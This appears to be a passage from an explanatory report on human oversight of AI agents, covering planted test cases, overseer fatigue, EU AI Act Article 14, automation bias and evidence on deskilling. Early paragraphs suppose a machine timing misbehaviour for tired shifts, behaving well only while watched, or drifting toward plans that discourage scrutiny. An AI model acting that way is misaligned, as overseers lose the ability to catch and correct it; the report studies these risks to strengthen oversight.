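A planted case is informative only if it is as hard to spot as the machine's best attempt. People can't write such cases for a machine much cleverer than they are. Another machine of similar ability could, but then the principal has to trust that machine. Cases copied from real incidents avoid this difficulty, though they show only what earlier and probably less capable machines did.

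Planted cases, breaks, rotation, separate roles and audits keep working when the overseer's judgement weakens, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, but some of them can fail when the subordinate machine is the problem. Breaks still work because a rested person is more alert regardless of what information the machine has, although a machine that learned the timetable could misbehave at the end of a shift, when the person is tired. Recording a view before seeing the machine's answer also holds up fairly well if the person forms it from evidence that the machine didn't select. Spells of manual work improve monitoring afterwards, but the machine may behave perfectly until they are over.

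A machine could also make its supervisor less attentive without being disloyal. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can arise when developers train agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training favours agents that produce such plans, and users then become less likely to look closely. One check they propose is to track whether an agent's style becomes smoother or more confident as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. No one has demonstrated the loop in a working system, but developers can weaken it with little effort by not counting an approval as a success until someone has independently checked a sample of approvals.

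### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

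These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include an AI company's use of agents to write its own code. Article 14 therefore does little for the human in a chain like Bostrom's.

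Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and found that they require oversight the evidence suggests people can't provide. The rules then give false assurance, because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed rather than those who chose the system.

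The evidence on automation bias supports much of this. Article 14 relies partly on overseers being aware of the bias, yet training and reminders had no measurable effect on it in professional aircrews. Having two people check separately is more promising than having them work together, as in a cockpit, though both people may still start from the same suggested match. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision.

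They conclude instead that oversight fails largely because developers design agents around the machine's needs rather than the overseer's, and that developers should build in the support people require. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, likewise wants institutions designed to anticipate overseers' failures and limit the damage. The wording of Article 14 gives their argument some support, because it requires systems that people can oversee effectively, and merely seating someone in front of a screen shouldn't satisfy it.

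Green doesn't propose removing people either. Before the public and its representatives approve the use of an algorithm, he wants agencies to show that it suits the job and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Anthropic's test with planted commands shows what such evidence could look like. An organisation that relied on permission requests would have had to report that its reviewers stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

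## Whether the supervisor's own skill lasts

Unlike fatigue, the loss of a supervisor's skill through lack of use can't be reversed by rest. It widens the capability gap even if no machine has improved. In the earlier example of a four-step chain with a 400-point advantage, each overseer faces a gap of 100 points and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. If the human principal lost 100 points of ability, the principal's success rate would fall to 76 per cent, and the chain's would fall from 52 to 46 per cent.

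### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how supervisors lose their skill, and it concerns factories and aircraft. It describes designers who automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but no longer gets daily practice at running the plant.

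Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for years may control it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

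Watching the machine is no easier, because the company installed it to do the job better than the operator, often by weighing more factors more quickly. The operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. One remedy was to have the computer use methods and a pace that the operator could follow, even if this was less efficient. In a chain like Bostrom's, that would give up much of the benefit of using smarter machines.

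Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators learn the least from their ordinary work. Her paper is mainly an argument and doesn't measure how quickly skill fades.

### From lost skill to careless training data

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge of the task, all of which supervision depends on. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite recordings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The recordings are weak evidence of a lost ability, because anyone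 who hands over part of a task will probably think less while doing it.

They warn that weakened judgement, like tiredness, could contribute to the loop described earlier, in which developers train agents on careless approvals and the next agents produce plans that people check even less.

The evidence for this loop is uneven, but careless approval is well documented. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, and Anthropic's paid testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous ones. If both figures came from the same people, an approval would lower the odds that an action was dangerous by only about 11 per cent, so the next agent would learn very little about danger from it. It is unknown whether lost skill contributed to those approvals, since inattention could explain them.

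Developers train models on human ratings and often judge agents by how frequently users object, but Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how much routine approvals count in training. They support the final step of their argument by analogy with flattery. Studies have found that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily, so training on approval could plausibly favour agents that discourage scrutiny.

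Some developers now use AI judges instead of human raters. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this removes a human check on training. Using AI judges would also keep tired people's approvals out of the training data, but a judge trained on human ratings might reward the same smooth plans that tired people approve.

### Colonoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurement of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, switching it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without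 it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

Other results fit less well with a loss of skill. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about as often as before. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questions whether doctors this experienced could lose real skill in three months. They may have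 changed their habits instead.

Norwegian researchers later tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using it. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a less well-tested measure than counting those that found an adenoma.

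| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss or gain. The less experienced group seemed to improve, but most of that improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Three doctors who had found fewer polyps from the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. In Poland, detection was lower than before even on days when the AI was on. A loss of skill could explain this if the AI only partly made up for it, but so could a busier clinic or a different mix of patients.

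Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. The Polish effect may therefore be temporary, which would fit Osmani's explanation. However, the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian results are also uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

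Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have been improving for other reasons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish finding a "contested first signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that medical AI had reduced doctors' unaided skill.

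### Learning to program with an assistant

There is better evidence that AI can stop people learning a new skill, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

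The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people need for supervising coding agents. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned the skill.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39 per cent, while another four repeatedly asked it to find or fix their mistakes and averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

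The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure how much people forget over years. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because chat users at least have to work out what to ask.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects from randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After using AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. An overseer who has all the necessary knowledge but gives up early is still likely to miss faults that take persistence to find.

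### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) describes a "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but those skills may fade as Claude does more of the coding. One person worried more about losing the skills to supervise Claude than about being unable to do the work alone. Another explained that tracking down a difficult bug used to mean reading a lot of irrelevant code, which gradually built up a picture of the whole system, whereas Claude now goes straight to the problem. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger only someone with experience would have recognised.

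Some colleagues were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but thought they could regain them if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

Self-reports may also miss much of the decline. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not realise how much skill they have lost, and often play it down. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), users of an AI planning tool described getting worse at planning and checking quality by hand. Confidence can fade as well. One physicist always checked the AI's work, but sometimes felt self-doubt even when disagreeing with it. Such a person might defer to the AI even after spotting a real mistake.

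### People who never learn the skill

The Polish doctors and most of Anthropic's senior engineers learned their work before AI could do it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the most visible kind of harm and, in principle, the simplest to treat. Comparison with earlier results shows the decline, and renewed practice can reverse it. People who have worked with AI from the beginning have no earlier results to compare with, so an organisation could easily fail to notice what they never learned.

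Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were benefiting from the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. In a chain meant to last fifty years, nearly all the human overseers would eventually belong to that later generation.

Fewer newcomers may get the chance to learn. The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company now hires more people with long experience because their intuition has become more valuable. Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. It makes sense for one company to hire people whom others have trained, but if every company did so, there would soon be too few of them.

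Data on how people use AI can't show whether this is already happening. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that such data mostly show people using expertise they already have, not whether they are developing more. Fan doesn't claim that AI has reduced learning across the population.

Results from medical training are more hopeful than those from the programming trial. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these doctors detected more adenomas while using AI, but how they would later perform without it is unknown. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent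 work than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. The results may differ from programming because a trainee still has to examine the bowel and can learn from each mark on the screen, while a programmer whose assistant writes the whole program gets no practice at writing it.

### Whether overseers need the workers' skills

Perhaps overseers can lose some of these skills and still supervise well. A judge can rule on a surgeon's negligence without being able to operate, and a manager can run a department without doing every job in it. Some of Anthropic's engineers compare AI to earlier changes in programming. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but newer languages do this for them, and few people miss doing it.

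The comparison with programming languages is weaker than it looks, because an agent makes many decisions about what the program should do, while the software that translates a program into machine instructions makes none. Judges hear opposing sides and expert witnesses, and a higher court can correct them. Many managers once did the work they now manage.

In a small, direct test by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with stronger Python skills tended to catch more hidden defects, but experienced users of agents did not. This suggests that supervising agents is not a separate skill that people pick up by doing it. The Yang–Mills committee left the steps of the proof to a computer, but its members still needed their own knowledge of physics to judge the theorem.

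The case for different skills becomes stronger as machines improve. A principal couldn't do a superintelligent agent's work even with unlimited practice, so they would need to be good at asking questions, finding contradictions and deciding what evidence would justify an approval. It isn't clear that people can learn to do this well in a field where they have never done the work themselves.

AI could help teach supervisors the skills they need. In a randomised trial, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that university students learned more physics from a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on later exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss. These results suggest that AI teaches best when learners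 do some of the work themselves, but people with a deadline usually want the answer.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine, but with an agent they have to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve.

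### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general ways of solving problems as well as particular emergencies. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Some Anthropic engineers do this with problems they know Claude could solve.

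An organisation may find it hard to make everyone follow their example. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the next pilot reduced this only to about 25 per cent.

Airlines have dealt with this problem for much longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. US rules also require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, though a legal minimum doesn't show how much practice is enough.

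Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who rarely practised flying by hand could still do it well. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Supervising AI agents is almost entirely mental work, so the pilots' skill at hand-flying is little reassurance. Supervisors would need to practise diagnosing problems as well as carrying out familiar procedures.

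How often people need to practise is very uncertain. *The enrichment paradox* estimates that several skills decline at rates between 0.2 and 4.7 per cent a month. If those rates stayed constant, people would lose half of the slowest-declining skill in about 29 years and half of the fastest-declining one in about 15 months. The estimates come from fitting a model to studies that weren't designed to measure rates of decline, including the disputed Polish one.

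Skills also last longer when people keep practising well after first mastering them, according to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. For newcomers, a long period of training without AI might therefore do more good than occasional refreshers later. But according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), nobody has measured how well people who supervise AI keep their ability to find errors over many years. It also warns that equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning, so an organisation would need to test what its overseers can do unaided instead of counting their hours of practice.
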